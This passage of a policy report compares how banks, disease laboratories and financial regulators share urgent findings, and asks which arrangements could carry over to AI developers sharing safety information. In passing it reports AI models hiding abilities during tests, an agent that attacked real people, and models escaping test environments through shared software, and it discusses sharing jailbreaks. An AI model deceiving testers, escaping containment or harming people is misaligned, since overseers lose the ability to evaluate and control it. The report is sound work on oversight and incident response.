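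### The councils that shield talks with government

Companies and officials also need to discuss weaknesses that feeds can't describe. US law normally requires committees that advise the government to meet in public, where attackers could learn about those weaknesses. In March 2006, DHS created the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council (CIPAC) and exempted it from that law (DHS, *Notice of the Renewal of the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council Charter*, 2023). CIPAC brought together government agencies and councils of companies from each essential industry.

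The Trump administration abruptly ended CIPAC in March 2025, which alarmed companies that ran essential services, according to Smart Cities Dive. In early 2026, Adrienne Lotto of the American Public Power Association, which represents publicly owned electricity utilities, told Congress that CIPAC's liability protections had been critical to open discussion, CyberScoop reported.

ANCHOR-CI replaced CIPAC after a gap of more than 15 months. Rural Health Information Hub's *Establishment of the Alliance of National Councils for Homeland Operational Resilience* (2026) summarises the official notice, which appeared in the Federal Register on 1 July 2026. CISA manages ANCHOR-CI and appoints its members. Its councils cover designated infrastructure sectors, particular industries, regions, and threats that affect several sectors. Important meetings are still exempt from transparency laws, though CyberScoop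 describes how the exemption works as a key difference from CIPAC.

Frontier AI is not a designated sector, so the councils on cross-sector threats would be the most natural place for its developers. But developers should be careful about relying on these councils. According to ExecutiveGov, ANCHOR-CI has an initial term of two years, which the secretary of homeland security may extend. A homeland security secretary ended its predecessor with little warning.

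### Which parts would work for AI?

Banks can use an attack indicator quickly because it is small and has a standard form. Evidence that a model misbehaves is neither small nor standardised. Suppose a developer finds that its model hid an ability in 6 of 200 test runs. To use this finding, a rival would need to know what the test asked, which tools the model had and how the developer recognised the deception. It would then have to run a similar test on its own model, which might take days and produce a different result.

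The comparison below is a judgement about which cybersecurity arrangement best fits each kind of AI finding.

| AI finding | What the sender provides | What the recipient does | Closest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile account or stolen access key | Network address, payment details or key identifier | Searches for it and blocks it, often within minutes | ISAC or automated feed |
| Jailbreak | Example prompts and success rate | Tests its own model, often within hours | ISAC with expert analysts |
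| Flaw in shared software | Description and, if possible, a repair | Repairs its systems before publication | Spectre and Meltdown embargo |
| Hidden ability or deception | Test design, transcripts and known uncertainties | Repeats the experiment and interprets the result | No close match; a small expert group like Conficker's |

AI developers could therefore use the ISAC model, with few changes, to share information about hostile accounts and stolen keys. The automated feed's history suggests starting with a small group whose members all contribute, and not measuring success by the number of indicators received.

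Anonymity would be harder for an AI hub to copy. An anonymous report from a bank could have come from any of a large number of banks, but one about a very capable AI model could have come from only a few companies. Any transcripts in the report might reveal which one, because models have recognisable writing styles. The hub might have to send out a description of the problem first, and release transcripts only if the sender agrees.

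The legal protection might not extend to AI safety information either. The 2015 Act covers information about cybersecurity threats and weaknesses, which could plausibly include stolen keys and some jailbreaks. It probably doesn't cover evidence that a model deceived its developer with no attacker involved. Companies would then have the least protection for sharing such findings, which they already have the most reason to keep quiet.

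The evidence that sharing reduces harm is also strongest for the cases least like model misbehaviour. The Conficker group blocked a known route to millions of computers, and its members could check daily whether they had succeeded. A fair test of ordinary ISAC alerts would compare similar companies with and without access, which is difficult because the companies that join may already have better security. If companies shared much less during the Act's lapses, legal protection probably matters a great deal, but we still wouldn't know how many attacks the missing warnings could have stopped.

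## What do disease outbreak networks show about sharing data fast?

Disease outbreaks offer a closer model than cybersecurity for sharing findings that other experts have to reproduce before they can interpret them. Laboratories do this work in every outbreak, often while competing to publish first. Rival laboratories shared results daily in 2003 and identified a new virus in a month, but in January 2020 laboratories in China had the genome of another new virus for nine days before anyone published it.

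### How rival laboratories found the SARS virus

Severe acute respiratory syndrome (SARS) appeared in southern China in November 2002. According to *Progress in Global Surveillance and Response Capacity*, the World Health Organization (WHO), the UN's health agency, did not receive a report of it for three months. WHO issued a global alert on 12 March 2003. Its staff telephoned leading laboratories over the following weekend, and by 17 March it had a network of 11 laboratories in 9 countries.

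The laboratories held a conference call every day. They posted microscope pictures, test recipes and genetic sequences on a secure website, and sent each other samples from patients. They could use the shared data only for the joint project, and needed approval from the laboratory it came from before passing it to anyone else.

The first virus suspected, human metapneumovirus, was not the cause. It causes respiratory infections in children, and a Hong Kong laboratory reported signs of it on 18 March. The Rotterdam laboratory that had discovered the virus sent out test kits, and by 21 March it had found no metapneumovirus in samples from a group of patients in Germany. On the same day, scientists at the University of Hong Kong isolated a different virus, and a US laboratory confirmed two days later that it was a coronavirus. Some patients had metapneumovirus, so the Rotterdam team infected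 monkeys with one virus, the other or both. The coronavirus by itself was enough to cause the full disease. On 16 April the network announced that the coronavirus was the cause.

Journals would have been far too slow for sharing data during the 2003 SARS epidemic. In *Anatomy of the Epidemiological Literature on the 2003 SARS Outbreaks*, Xing, Hejblum and colleagues (2010) found that less than a quarter of the epidemiological papers they reviewed came out during the epidemic.

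Science (2003) describes stiff competition behind the network's united front, and Albert Osterhaus, who led the Rotterdam laboratory, admitted that he wanted to beat his rivals. But no laboratory had the patients, the animal facilities and all the necessary techniques, so each needed the others. The rules also protected credit. Osterhaus's laboratory sent pieces of the coronavirus genome to the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), which earned him and a colleague co-authorship of the resulting paper. WHO brought the laboratories together, did not compete with them for the discovery, and publicly gave them full credit (WHO, 2003). MIT Technology Review contrasts this collaboration with the search for the AIDS virus, which individual laboratories mostly conducted in secret.

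The network could not help scientists who weren't free to share their findings. Enserink (2003) found that a military laboratory in Beijing had isolated the SARS virus first, but did not publicise it because officials were blaming the disease on chlamydia, a type of bacteria. Chinese laboratories joined the network only after it had identified the coronavirus.

The SARS network is a better model for jointly investigating an AI incident than for giving the first warning of one. UK AISI took 12 weeks to publish its study of why an agent had attacked real people. Several developers could have run the same scenario on their own models and compared results every day, which might have shown sooner whether the cause was specific to one company's training.

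### A deadline for notifying, and a way around silence

After SARS, WHO's members rewrote the International Health Regulations, which are legally binding. The 2005 version gives a country 48 hours to assess an urgent event, and another 24 hours to notify WHO if the event might become an international emergency. Officials have to answer four questions:

- Is the effect on public health serious?
- Is the event unusual or unexpected?
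- Is there a significant risk that it will spread to other countries?
- Is there a significant risk that it will lead to restrictions on travel or trade?

A country must notify WHO if the answer to any two of these questions is yes. A cluster of unexplained pneumonia can meet this test before anyone knows the cause. The AI laws in California and New York mostly require harm to have occurred, such as a death or injury. A developer could answer similar questions about a model that had learned to hide an ability, and report it while the cause was still unknown.

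The Regulations also let WHO act on unofficial reports and ask a government to verify them. One source is ProMED, a service of the International Society for Infectious Diseases that has circulated outbreak reports from doctors, the press and others since 1994. At the end of December 2019, it reported unexplained pneumonia in Wuhan. On 24 February 2003, more than two weeks before WHO's first SARS alert, an automated system called the Global Public Health Intelligence Network picked up evidence that hospital workers in Guangzhou were falling ill in alarming numbers, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *SARS*.

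An AI hub could work the same way by accepting reports from outside researchers and asking the developer to confirm or deny them within a day. If the developer refused to answer, the hub could still issue a warning.

### Indonesia and the bargain behind GISAID

Fast sharing is harder when contributors think others will profit from their data. In 2006 scientists feared a pandemic of H5N1 bird flu, which had killed about 60 percent of the people known to have caught it. *Data, disease and diplomacy* (Elbe and Buckland-Merrett, 2017) describes how scientists held back genetic sequences for fear that others would publish first. Some affected governments did not want WHO to release their data without permission, so a US database kept H5N1 sequences in a password-protected section. In August 2006 more than 70 scientists signed a letter in *Nature* proposing a new system for sharing sequences, the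 Global Initiative on Sharing All Influenza Data (GISAID).

Four months later, Indonesia, which had the most human cases of H5N1, stopped sending its virus samples to WHO's network, and the dispute continued through 2007. Companies were using samples from affected countries to develop vaccines without consulting those countries, many of which could not afford the vaccines. Indonesia's refusal came too late to have inspired GISAID, though people sometimes assume it did, but it made the need for acceptable terms much more obvious. GISAID's organisers negotiated those terms during the dispute and launched the database in May 2008.

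GISAID is free to anyone who proves their identity and accepts its access agreement. Users must credit the laboratories that supplied the data, try to involve them in the research, and not pass the data to unregistered people. They may develop commercial products from the data, but contributors keep any rights they already had. A laboratory in Jakarta could therefore upload a sequence on Monday and a team in London could analyse it that afternoon, but the London team would have to credit the laboratory and try to collaborate with it.

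Elbe and Buckland-Merrett concluded that the bargain sped up sharing during outbreaks and built trust with countries that had been reluctant to share. Their evidence came partly from interviews with people who had helped create GISAID, but the database's later growth supports their conclusion. By January 2026, one dashboard built on GISAID data drew on more than 17 million viruses. The agreement did not guarantee anyone a vaccine. WHO's members addressed vaccine access separately in 2011, when they agreed that companies using influenza samples from WHO's network would contribute money and supplies such as vaccines.

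### When the hub cuts people off

GISAID's identity checks let it enforce its data-sharing terms, but also decide who can work with the data. In March 2023 it suspended researchers who had used Chinese data they found in the database for a report on the origin of COVID-19. It restored their access a day later as a "show of goodwill", according to Science Chronicle's *GISAID temporarily lifts ban on authors of Zenodo report* (2025).

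A longer dispute concerns GISAID's automatic data feeds to websites tracking the coronavirus. On 1 October 2025, GISAID stopped updating its feed to Nextstrain, which had used it since early 2020 to map how the virus was evolving. Bedford and Neher (2025) report in *Interruption to GISAID-based SARS-CoV-2 sequence analyses* that GISAID said its resources were limited and that few people downloaded a related data package. Nextstrain's team replied that the package was a by-product and that the feed's main purpose was to keep Nextstrain's public website up to date.

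GISAID's *Facts surrounding data-related complaints, 20 January 2026* (2026) defends the decision to end this feed and three others. GISAID accuses one scientist of sharing login details, and one dashboard developer of letting anonymous visitors download contributors' data. Both would seriously breach the bargain. The complaint about Nextstrain is weaker, because it concerns low demand for the data packages. GISAID also says it offered to produce Nextstrain's evolutionary trees itself and that Nextstrain's developer never followed up. Nextstrain had objected to this plan because it keeps changing its methods and wants to keep its analyses separate from other people's.

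GISAID's SARS-CoV-2 data feed was still off in February 2026, when Bedford and Neher said in *Joint response to GISAID regarding termination of SARS-CoV-2 data feeds* (2026) that they did not expect it to return. Nextstrain still publishes analyses based on open archives, but they cover less of the world because many countries submit mainly to GISAID. Think Global Health describes an alternative with open but traceable access and stronger guarantees that analysts would keep it.

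An AI hub would have the same power over its members. A developer that built its safeguards around a stream of shared jailbreaks could find them out of date if the hub suddenly stopped sending new ones. The hub should be able to act at once against anyone who leaks, but a member accused of a lesser breach should get written reasons, time to correct the problem and an appeal to someone outside the hub. GISAID's own compliance board reviewed an appeal from one of the dashboards. An internal review is better than none, but it is unlikely to satisfy a member that distrusts GISAID.

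### The coronavirus genome, day by day

The delay in publishing the COVID-19 virus's genome had little to do with the speed of the science. Associated Press' *China delayed releasing coronavirus information for days at start of outbreak* (2020) supplies most of the dates below:

- **27 December 2019:** Vision Medicals, a commercial laboratory, had pieced together most of the genome and alerted officials in Wuhan.
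- **28 December:** Virologist Lili Ren submitted a nearly complete sequence to GenBank, a US government archive, according to the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *E&C Investigation Reveals China’s Lack of COVID-19 Transparency*. GenBank never made that submission public.
- **2 January 2020:** A team at the Wuhan Institute of Virology had the full genome.
- **3 January:** China's National Health Commission ordered laboratories to hand their samples to approved institutions or destroy them. It also barred them from publishing without permission. China's own disease control centre obtained a complete genome that day, according to Tan, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Novel Coronavirus Genome Identified in a Cluster of Pneumonia Cases*.
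- **5 January:** Zhang Yongzhen's laboratory in Shanghai had also decoded the virus, and he warned the Commission that it was "likely infectious".
- **6 January:** China's top health official ordered Zhang's laboratory closed, according to Associated Press' *Toxic*.
- **11 January:** Zhang published the genome on virological.org, a website for researchers, without official approval.
- **12 January:** Three state institutions published their own sequences.

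Because of the delay, scientists in Thailand who found a new coronavirus in a traveller from Wuhan had no Chinese sequence to compare it with. Researchers elsewhere could not use the genome to design tests and vaccines. Jesse Bloom, a virologist, told the Sun Journal that getting the sequence two weeks earlier would have made a tangible difference to many people's lives.

Nobody can say how many lives would have been saved if the coronavirus genome had been published sooner. The outbreak grew 100- to 200-fold between 2 and 30 January 2020, according to Chinese data. At a steady rate, it would have grown about four- to sixfold in the nine days before Zhang published the genome. Publishing earlier would not have prevented all that growth, since a genome doesn't show how easily a virus spreads between people. Chinese authorities did not warn of such spread until 20 January, and that delay may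 have caused more deaths than the delay in publishing the genome.

Early in the COVID-19 outbreak, WHO officials complained privately that China was technically meeting its obligations under the International Health Regulations while withholding the details they needed. One said that China sent information 15 minutes before it appeared on state television. WHO had no power to compel China to share more, and praised it in public, probably to encourage it to share more. A notification deadline for AI companies could fail in the same way if a company sent a brief notice on time but withheld the test results.

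### Punishing the first to report

Zhang lost access to his laboratory the day after his private warning, before he published anything. *Chinese scientist who first published COVID sequence stages protest* (Kang, 2024) reports that further demotions and setbacks followed. In April 2024 he was evicted from another laboratory and staged a sit-in outside it. Think Global Health links the eviction to an expired collaboration agreement, so it may not have been a delayed punishment. He regained access after the protest, according to Chemistry World's *Chinese scientist who published Sars-CoV-2 genome without approval regains access to lab*. The honours he had received abroad did not protect him in China. In another case, a former official told the Associated Press that the head of a Chinese virus institute had to retire over the release of data from the Wuhan market.

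Countries can suffer for reporting too. South Africa told WHO about a new coronavirus variant on 24 November 2021, and its scientists announced it publicly the next day. Within hours, Britain suspended flights from six southern African countries, and the United States and the European Union soon restricted travel as well. WHO named the variant Omicron on 26 November. South Africa's government complained that the bans punished it for being good at detecting variants. Dutch officials then found Omicron in samples taken before South Africa's announcement, so the variant had reached Europe before the first bans.

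The travel bans may have given some countries a little more time, but they also showed every government that a country can be harmed by finding a variant first. A government could avoid that harm by not reporting a variant, or by doing less genetic sequencing so that it never finds one. Reduced sequencing is harder to detect, and it leaves no finding for anyone to reveal. The Regulations require countries not to restrict travel more than necessary, and WHO advised against blanket bans but could not stop them.

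AI developers are similarly tempted to avoid testing, because a company that never tests its model for deception has nothing to report. The withdrawal of Anthropic's models in June 2026 gives them another reason not to report problems. A company that reports a jailbreak could lose its product, while rivals with the same weakness gain its customers. Unless harm is imminent, officials should try the jailbreak on other companies' models before restricting only the company that reported it.

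However, an AI developer creates its model, whereas South Africa did not create Omicron, so it would be wrong to protect a developer from all consequences of a flaw it caused through carelessness. Aviation protects pilots' reports of honest mistakes but not crimes or accidents, and that compromise fits AI better than complete immunity.

### The Pandemic Agreement's missing annex

WHO's members adopted a legally binding Pandemic Agreement on 20 May 2025, but left the hardest part to negotiate to an annex on Pathogen Access and Benefit-Sharing (PABS). Under the annex, countries would rapidly share dangerous pathogens and their genetic sequences, and in return would get fair access to the resulting vaccines, tests and treatments. The Agreement does not open for signature until WHO's members adopt the annex.

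Countries missed their first deadline for agreeing on the WHO Pandemic Agreement's annex, which covers sharing pathogen samples and data and the benefits that come from them. On 22 May 2026 they gave themselves another year, according to *PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement* (Buder, 2026). A group of African countries and the European Union have since proposed competing systems. Both include a laboratory network coordinated by WHO, recognised databases and binding contracts. They differ over where to keep samples and data, who may pass them on, and when a company that uses them becomes obliged to give something in return. Countries also disagree about whether the annex should contain complete standard contracts or only minimum terms, with WHO negotiating the rest with each manufacturer.

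In September, one of the Pandemic Agreement's original negotiators warned against further delay (Health Policy Watch, *Pandemic Agreement Negotiator Warns Against Losing Momentum*, 2026). France's ambassador for global health joined the leadership of the talks in November (Cullinan, *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks*, 2026). After the latest round, countries again promised to finish the annex in time for the World Health Assembly in May 2027 (WHO, *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex*, 2026).

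If they succeed, the annex will have taken two years longer than the Agreement itself. AI developers should not delay urgent warnings while they negotiate a settlement like this. They could start by agreeing that anyone who uses a shared finding to build a filter or a test must give the contributor a copy. Even the company with the strongest safeguards would then get something back. Payments and access for smaller developers or poorer countries could come later.

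### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

Giving researchers credit is the easiest part of the disease model to copy. OpenAI's non-disclosure agreement for its biological bounty programme covers all of a researcher's prompts and findings, which is almost the reverse of GISAID's terms. A hub could instead record who found a flaw and when, let that person approve wider distribution, and name them when the embargo ends. Company safety teams might value this too, since many of their members publish research.

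But credit is worth less to the company that employs them. AI companies cannot all win the same customer in the way that several laboratories can share authorship of a paper. Disease laboratories have some commercial interests too. Osterhaus's laboratory had licensed the rights to develop metapneumovirus vaccines for a down payment of $10 million, and it still helped to show that this virus did not cause SARS. That is encouraging, but the finding did not reflect badly on any product the laboratory sold.

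The reasons for secrecy also differ between AI and disease outbreaks. Governments argue over who owns a pathogen, and companies patent vaccines, but a virus spreading between people isn't anyone's trade secret, because researchers in any affected country can take a sample from a patient. An AI company completely controls its unreleased model, and evidence of a flaw may reveal how the company trained it.

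The hardest difference to overcome is that AI safety findings are harder for outsiders to check. Once Zhang had posted the genome, any well-equipped laboratory with a patient's sample could check the sequence against it. If a developer reports that its unreleased model hid an ability, a rival can run the same test on its own model, but a different result would not show that the report was wrong. Only someone with access to the original model can confirm it. CAISI and UK AISI sometimes have that access, so they could reproduce a result and tell other developers without sharing the model.

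## What happened when regulators and banks had to act together within days?

The laboratories that identified the SARS virus took about a month. In September 1998, American officials and rival banks had only a few days to stop a failing investment fund from disrupting financial markets, and they succeeded. Ten years later, officials tried the same method to save a much larger firm, the investment bank Lehman Brothers, but the bank went bankrupt.

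### What regulators knew about the failing fund

Long-Term Capital Management (LTCM) was a hedge fund, a lightly regulated fund for wealthy investors. Its partners included two Nobel laureates and a former vice chairman of the Federal Reserve (the Fed), the US central bank. The fund bet, mostly with borrowed money, that unusual gaps between the prices of similar bonds would close. At the end of 1997 it held $28 of assets for every dollar of its own capital.

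On 17 August 1998, Russia suspended payments on some of its debt. Investors around the world sold risky bonds, the gaps between yields on risky and safe bonds widened, and the hedge fund LTCM lost $1.8 billion that month. LTCM had more than 75 trading partners, and if it had defaulted, they would all have rushed to close their trades at once. McDonough (1998), the president of the New York Fed, told Congress he had feared that some markets would stop working for a day or longer, and that ordinary businesses would have to pay more to borrow.

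Three agencies had already seen part of the problem, according to GAO's *Long-Term Capital Management* (1999):

| Agency | What it had | When |
|---|---|---|
| Federal Reserve | A survey of banks that named LTCM as a large fund but raised no concerns | December 1997 to January 1998 |
| Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) | Accounts showing LTCM's heavy borrowing and more than $1 trillion in derivatives, contracts whose value depends on other prices | March 1998 |
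| Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) | Market reports of LTCM's losses, and a survey of brokers that found no serious exposure | August 1998 |

None of the agencies thought its information was important enough to share. Sharing might not have been enough, because the agencies mostly looked at what each bank could lose after selling the assets LTCM had pledged as security. By that measure, the fund seemed to pose no threat to any bank. GAO thought the agencies would have had a better chance of seeing the danger if they had added up the full exposure to LTCM across industries.

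### Six days in September

- **Friday 18 September:** McDonough telephoned senior Wall Street executives about the markets. Everyone he spoke to brought up LTCM. A firm that was helping LTCM raise money asked the fund's partners if it could show the Fed what it knew. The partners preferred to do this themselves, and invited the Fed to visit.
- **Sunday 20 September:** Officials from the New York Fed and the Treasury went to LTCM's offices in Connecticut. They learned that its trades were far larger than other firms imagined.
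- **Monday 21 September:** LTCM lost another $500 million. The Fed contacted Goldman Sachs, Merrill Lynch and J.P. Morgan, the firms it thought knew most about the fund.
- **Tuesday 22 September:** The three firms met at the Fed early in the morning and added the Swiss bank UBS. Two working groups looked for a way to take over LTCM's bonds and shares, and decided it was not feasible. A third planned a joint purchase of the fund by its creditors. At 8:30 pm, the Fed brought in a wider group of firms.
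- **Wednesday 23 September:** The talks stopped for a rival offer from Warren Buffett's company Berkshire Hathaway, the insurer AIG and Goldman Sachs. LTCM had about an hour to accept, and said it could not get its investors' approval in time. The creditors resumed shortly after 1 pm and agreed on a deal about five hours later.

Regulators and banks had almost no time to spare. The President's Working Group on Financial Markets, which brings together the Treasury, the Fed, the SEC and the CFTC, concluded in *Hedge Funds, Leverage, and the Lessons of Long-Term Capital Management* (1999) that LTCM could have defaulted that same Wednesday.

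Fourteen firms put in about $3.6 billion and received a 90 percent stake in the fund. Eleven of them paid about $300 million each, Société Générale paid $125 million, and Lehman Brothers and Paribas paid $100 million each, according to GAO's *Responses to Questions Concerning Long-Term Capital Management and Related Events* (2000). Bear Stearns, which processed LTCM's trades, and Crédit Agricole took part in the talks but declined to pay. The 14 firms had all their money back by the end of 1999.

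The deal made sense for most of them. A large creditor stood to lose between $300 million and $500 million if LTCM collapsed, so investing $300 million was reasonable as long as enough others paid too. But a firm that refused while the others paid would avoid the loss without paying anything. The Fed's invitation probably discouraged this free-riding, because every firm could see who attended and who refused. Fed officials told GAO that the creditors were unlikely to have cooperated without them. The officials were judging their own work, but the evidence supports them. LTCM's losses had been common knowledge for about two weeks, and on Tuesday morning the three firms knew of no other rescue effort.

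Fed officials had no right to inspect LTCM's books, so they relied on what the partners told them. The CFTC did have that right, but the Fed did not contact it. According to GAO, the Treasury did not tell the CFTC about the fund's problems until 23 September, the day of the deal.

### What the industry built afterwards

In January 1999, 12 large banks formed the Counterparty Risk Management Policy Group to improve how financial firms judge the risk of trading with one another. Gerald Corrigan of Goldman Sachs, a former president of the New York Fed, and Stephen Thieke of J.P. Morgan led the group, as American Banker's *Group to Develop Capital Markets Risk Standards* reports. Bear Stearns and Lehman Brothers were members.

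The group recommended regular high-level meetings with regulators, and reports naming the trading partners to which each bank was most exposed. Both would be voluntary, informal and confidential. GAO objected that a bank could withhold information and that regulators could not check what they received. According to American Banker's *Industry Panel Proposes Mild, Voluntary Rules On Hedge Fund Risks*, the proposals also fell far short of what the President's Working Group wanted.

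A narrower effort in 2005 produced much better evidence of success. It concerned credit derivatives, contracts that pay out if a borrower defaults. Trading had grown so fast that 14 large dealers had 153,860 trades whose terms the two sides had not formally confirmed. Many dealers still processed trades by hand. Some customers also passed their side of a contract to someone else without telling the dealer, so the dealer did not always know who owed it money. Regulators told GAO that a dealer that refused to accept these transfers could lose customers to one that did (*Credit Derivatives*, 2007). No single regulator oversaw all 14 dealers or knew the size of the whole backlog.

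On 15 September 2005, the New York Fed brought the dealers together with their American, British, German and Swiss regulators. Nineteen days later, the major dealers (2005) sent Timothy Geithner, the New York Fed's president, a letter with deadlines. They promised to refuse transfers without written consent and to cut the number of trades unconfirmed for more than 30 days.

| Date | Promised cut | Trades unconfirmed for more than 30 days | Actual cut |
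|---|---|---|---|
| 30 September 2005 | – | 97,650 | – |
| 31 January 2006 | 30% | 45,288 | 54% |
| 30 April 2006 | 50% | 27,405 | 72% |
| 30 June 2006 | 70% | 15,997 | 84% |
| 31 October 2006 | – | 5,558 | 94% |

Staff from pairs of dealers sat in a room and compared their trades until almost all matched. The dealers also moved to automated systems, which confirmed 46 percent of trades at the start and 85 percent a year later. Each dealer sent its figures to a data company, Markit, which gave regulators only the combined totals.

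The backlog rose again to 11,940 by March 2007, partly because trading had grown and four more dealers had begun to report. That was still far below the starting point. The effort worked because everyone could count the backlog, the dealers wanted to fix it, and none of them could fix it alone.

### Bear Stearns and the Lehman weekend

In March 2008, Bear Stearns itself ran into trouble, and after four days of talks, officials and bankers agreed to sell it to JPMorgan Chase (*Testimony Offers Details of Bear Stearns Takeover*, The Tech, 2008). This time the Fed used public money, lending $29 billion to a new company that bought $30 billion of Bear Stearns' hard-to-sell assets. The Fed could recover the loan only from those assets.

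When Lehman Brothers came close to failing in September 2008, the New York Fed wanted banks to pay, as they had in 1998. *Report of Anton R. Valukas, Examiner* (2010), the official investigation for the bankruptcy court, describes a plan that Fed staff drafted on 10 September. Banks would get at most two hours' notice of a meeting, to limit leaks. The Fed would decide how much it was willing to lend but would not tell the banks.

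Twelve chief executives came to the New York Fed on the evening of Friday 12 September. Lehman was deliberately absent. So were Bank of America and Barclays, because either might buy Lehman. Treasury Secretary Henry Paulson asked the executives to work out how to help a buyer, mainly by financing the bad assets it did not want. If they could not, they would have to help deal with the consequences of Lehman's failure. "Not one penny will come from the Government," he said, according to the New York Fed's top lawyer, Thomas Baxter.

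Lehman's finance staff opened its books to the banks that weekend. The banks worried that they were subsidizing a bargain for a competitor, but agreed to provide at least $20 billion to help Barclays buy Lehman.

The deal then failed over a guarantee. The New York Fed wanted Barclays to guarantee Lehman's trades until the purchase was complete, as JPMorgan had done for Bear Stearns, but British rules required a shareholder vote first. Britain's Financial Services Authority (FSA) says its chairman warned Geithner on Saturday evening that a deal could raise "significant issues". Baxter said the New York Fed did not learn that the guarantee was a problem until late on Sunday. Both accounts may be true, because the FSA had not yet seen a proposal on Saturday and gave only a general warning.

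British officials also had doubts about the purchase itself. The Bank of England thought British banks were short of capital, and John Gieve, one of its officials, called the idea "crackers", according to Taipei Times (2009). By Sunday, the FSA's chairman was telling Geithner there could be no British solution without an American guarantee, as Channel 4's *How Britain could have saved Lehman Brothers* reports. Lehman filed for bankruptcy on Monday.

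The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission (FCIC), which investigated the crisis for Congress, puts more of the responsibility on the banks, saying they failed to agree on a rescue. The American officials who told Valukas that the banks had cooperated had a reason to blame London. But even full agreement among the banks would not have removed the British legal obstacle.

AIG, which had tried to help buy LTCM ten years earlier, needed rescuing too. An attempt to arrange private financing failed, and the Fed then lent AIG money on terms designed to be harsher than a private lender's, according to GAO. The Fed also expanded its emergency loans to investment banks, but the FCIC found that these measures did not stop the panic.

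### What personal contacts could not replace

In 1998 and 2008, Federal Reserve officials gathered the heads of competing firms in one building within hours. They came because they knew the people inviting them and because the Fed mattered to their business. Those relationships had less effect on what the banks could do once the meetings began.

Regulators and banks lacked good data. In 2008 the Policy Group was still recommending that firms get daily reports on what their trading partners owed them, according to A-Team Insight's *Counterparty Risk Should be Monitored Daily, Recommends CRMPG*. The monthly figures from the 2005 effort could not replace such reports, because they counted unconfirmed trades and did not show each dealer's numbers. Lehman's value was also in dispute. Bank of America's chief executive, Ken Lewis, told the FCIC that Lehman had overvalued its property and other assets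 by billions of dollars.

Officials also disagreed about what the law allowed. Ben Bernanke, who chaired the Fed, said in 2010 that it could have saved Lehman only by breaking the law, according to Money and Banking's *Financial Crisis*. The economist Laurence Ball, in *The Fed and Lehman Brothers* (2018), argues that Lehman had enough assets to secure a loan. The Fed's draft plan gives Ball some support, because it listed several legal problems but did not include a lack of authority to lend among them. However, staff wrote the plan before the banks had examined Lehman's books, so it doesn't show whether the assets were good enough.

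Banks also had less money to spare in 2008. The firms that rescued LTCM were mostly healthy and shared a cost of $3.6 billion. By the Lehman weekend, many banks were losing large sums and had little interest in another joint rescue.

### Moral hazard, favouritism and closed doors

Critics of the LTCM rescue worried about moral hazard, the danger that people take bigger risks when they expect someone to save them. Greenspan (1998), in *Private-sector refinancing of the large hedge fund, Long-Term Capital Management*, accepted that the Fed's involvement created some of this danger, but argued that it was small compared with the harm a panicked sale of LTCM's assets could have done to other people. The Fed had spent no public money, and the fund's owners had lost most of their investment. The partners' stake fell from about $1.6 billion at the start of 1998 to $30 million in November.

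That answers the criticism better for the owners than for the banks, which had lent to LTCM without checking its risks and then recovered everything they put into the rescue. Events in 2008 also suggest that bankers had learned to expect help. The SEC's chairman, Christopher Cox, told Valukas that most people at the Lehman meeting probably took Paulson's refusal to pay as a negotiating tactic and were surprised that he meant it. They had some reason to think so. Baxter said the public refusal was partly a bargaining strategy, and the Fed had privately considered lending if a buyer appeared.

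The charge of favouritism also has some support. The Fed regulated three of the 14 firms that rescued LTCM, and at least 10 had applications that needed its approval, then or later. McDonough said nobody had pressured any firm. GAO found no direct pressure, but thought a call from the Fed could have created indirect pressure. Goldman Sachs also had a conflict of interest, because it helped plan the creditors' rescue while taking part in Buffett's competing offer. McDonough had encouraged LTCM to take that offer seriously, and later described this as "as close to the edge as any central banker should ever go".

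Both sets of meetings were private, although their outcomes affected people who had no say in them. One argument for the secrecy is that news of the talks could have started the panic officials were trying to prevent. McDonough and Greenspan testified in public eight days after the LTCM deal, and an SEC official had watched the final meeting without taking part. But the public learned of the decisions only after officials had made them, and mostly from those officials.

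### What officials who convene AI developers could copy

If several AI companies discovered in the same week that their models had been escaping from test environments through the same program, officials at CAISI or the White House could call the companies' safety chiefs to a meeting that evening. In 1998, the Fed began with the three firms that knew most and added others once there was a plan to discuss. The same approach would suit AI, because 16 companies in one meeting would struggle to work out what a model did.

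Officials would need some of the facts beforehand. For example, they could keep a list of the main software and cloud suppliers that each developer uses. During the Hugging Face breach, they could then have looked up which other companies used Artifactory, the program OpenAI's models had escaped through. Officials would have to keep the list secret.

The 2005 effort offers a model for routine work between crises. Each developer could tell a neutral organisation how many warnings about its models it had received and how many were still unresolved after 30 days. The organisation would publish only the combined totals. Companies could then agree on targets without revealing whose safeguards were weakest. The counts would need common definitions, since one company might record 50 versions of a jailbreak as 50 warnings and another as one.

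The failed Barclays deal suggests involving foreign authorities from the start. If a British company had to restrict a model or a British data centre had to switch one off, officials in London would need to know what the Americans wanted and what British law allowed. A joint exercise could reveal a problem like the shareholder vote while there was still time to fix it. Lawyers should also work out in advance how antitrust law treats a meeting of rivals.

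Officials should be honest about what help they can offer. The Fed's bluff may have been meant to make banks pay more, but if a government bluffs AI companies once, they may doubt its next warning. It would also help to appoint an outside observer, keep a record to publish later, and exclude any company that hopes to profit from the outcome, for instance by buying a company in trouble.

### Where the comparison with banks fails

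LTCM's creditors joined the talks because its collapse would have cost them money directly. AI developers do not lend to one another, so officials would find it harder to get them to cooperate on a problem at one company.

Money also solved more of the problem in finance than it could in AI. The $3.6 billion gave LTCM's new owners time to sell its assets slowly, at better prices, but no payment can bring back stolen model weights. AI companies could pool other things, such as engineers, computing power and access to models for approved defenders, but these would help only if the damage could still be reversed.

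On both occasions, officials also had a weekend, when most markets were closed, to examine a failing firm. AI models run through the weekend, and although a company can halt its own systems, nobody can shut down the whole industry for two days. Developers would therefore have to take the most urgent steps before any meeting could start.

The Fed's invitation carried unusual weight because the Fed supervised some of the banks, traded with most of them and could lend in an emergency, but it still could not make Bear Stearns pay. CAISI has none of these powers, so companies could decline its invitation more easily.

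## What does antitrust law allow competitors to share?

US antitrust law leaves rival AI developers fairly free to warn one another about a dangerous flaw, but it is much stricter about what they may agree to do about it. If three companies tell each other about a jailbreak and each repairs its own model, they face little antitrust risk. If they also agree to delay their next models until all three have finished, a court could treat them like a cartel. Much of the 2026 debate about antitrust and AI safety fails to distinguish clearly between sharing information and agreeing on a response.

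### Two tests for agreements

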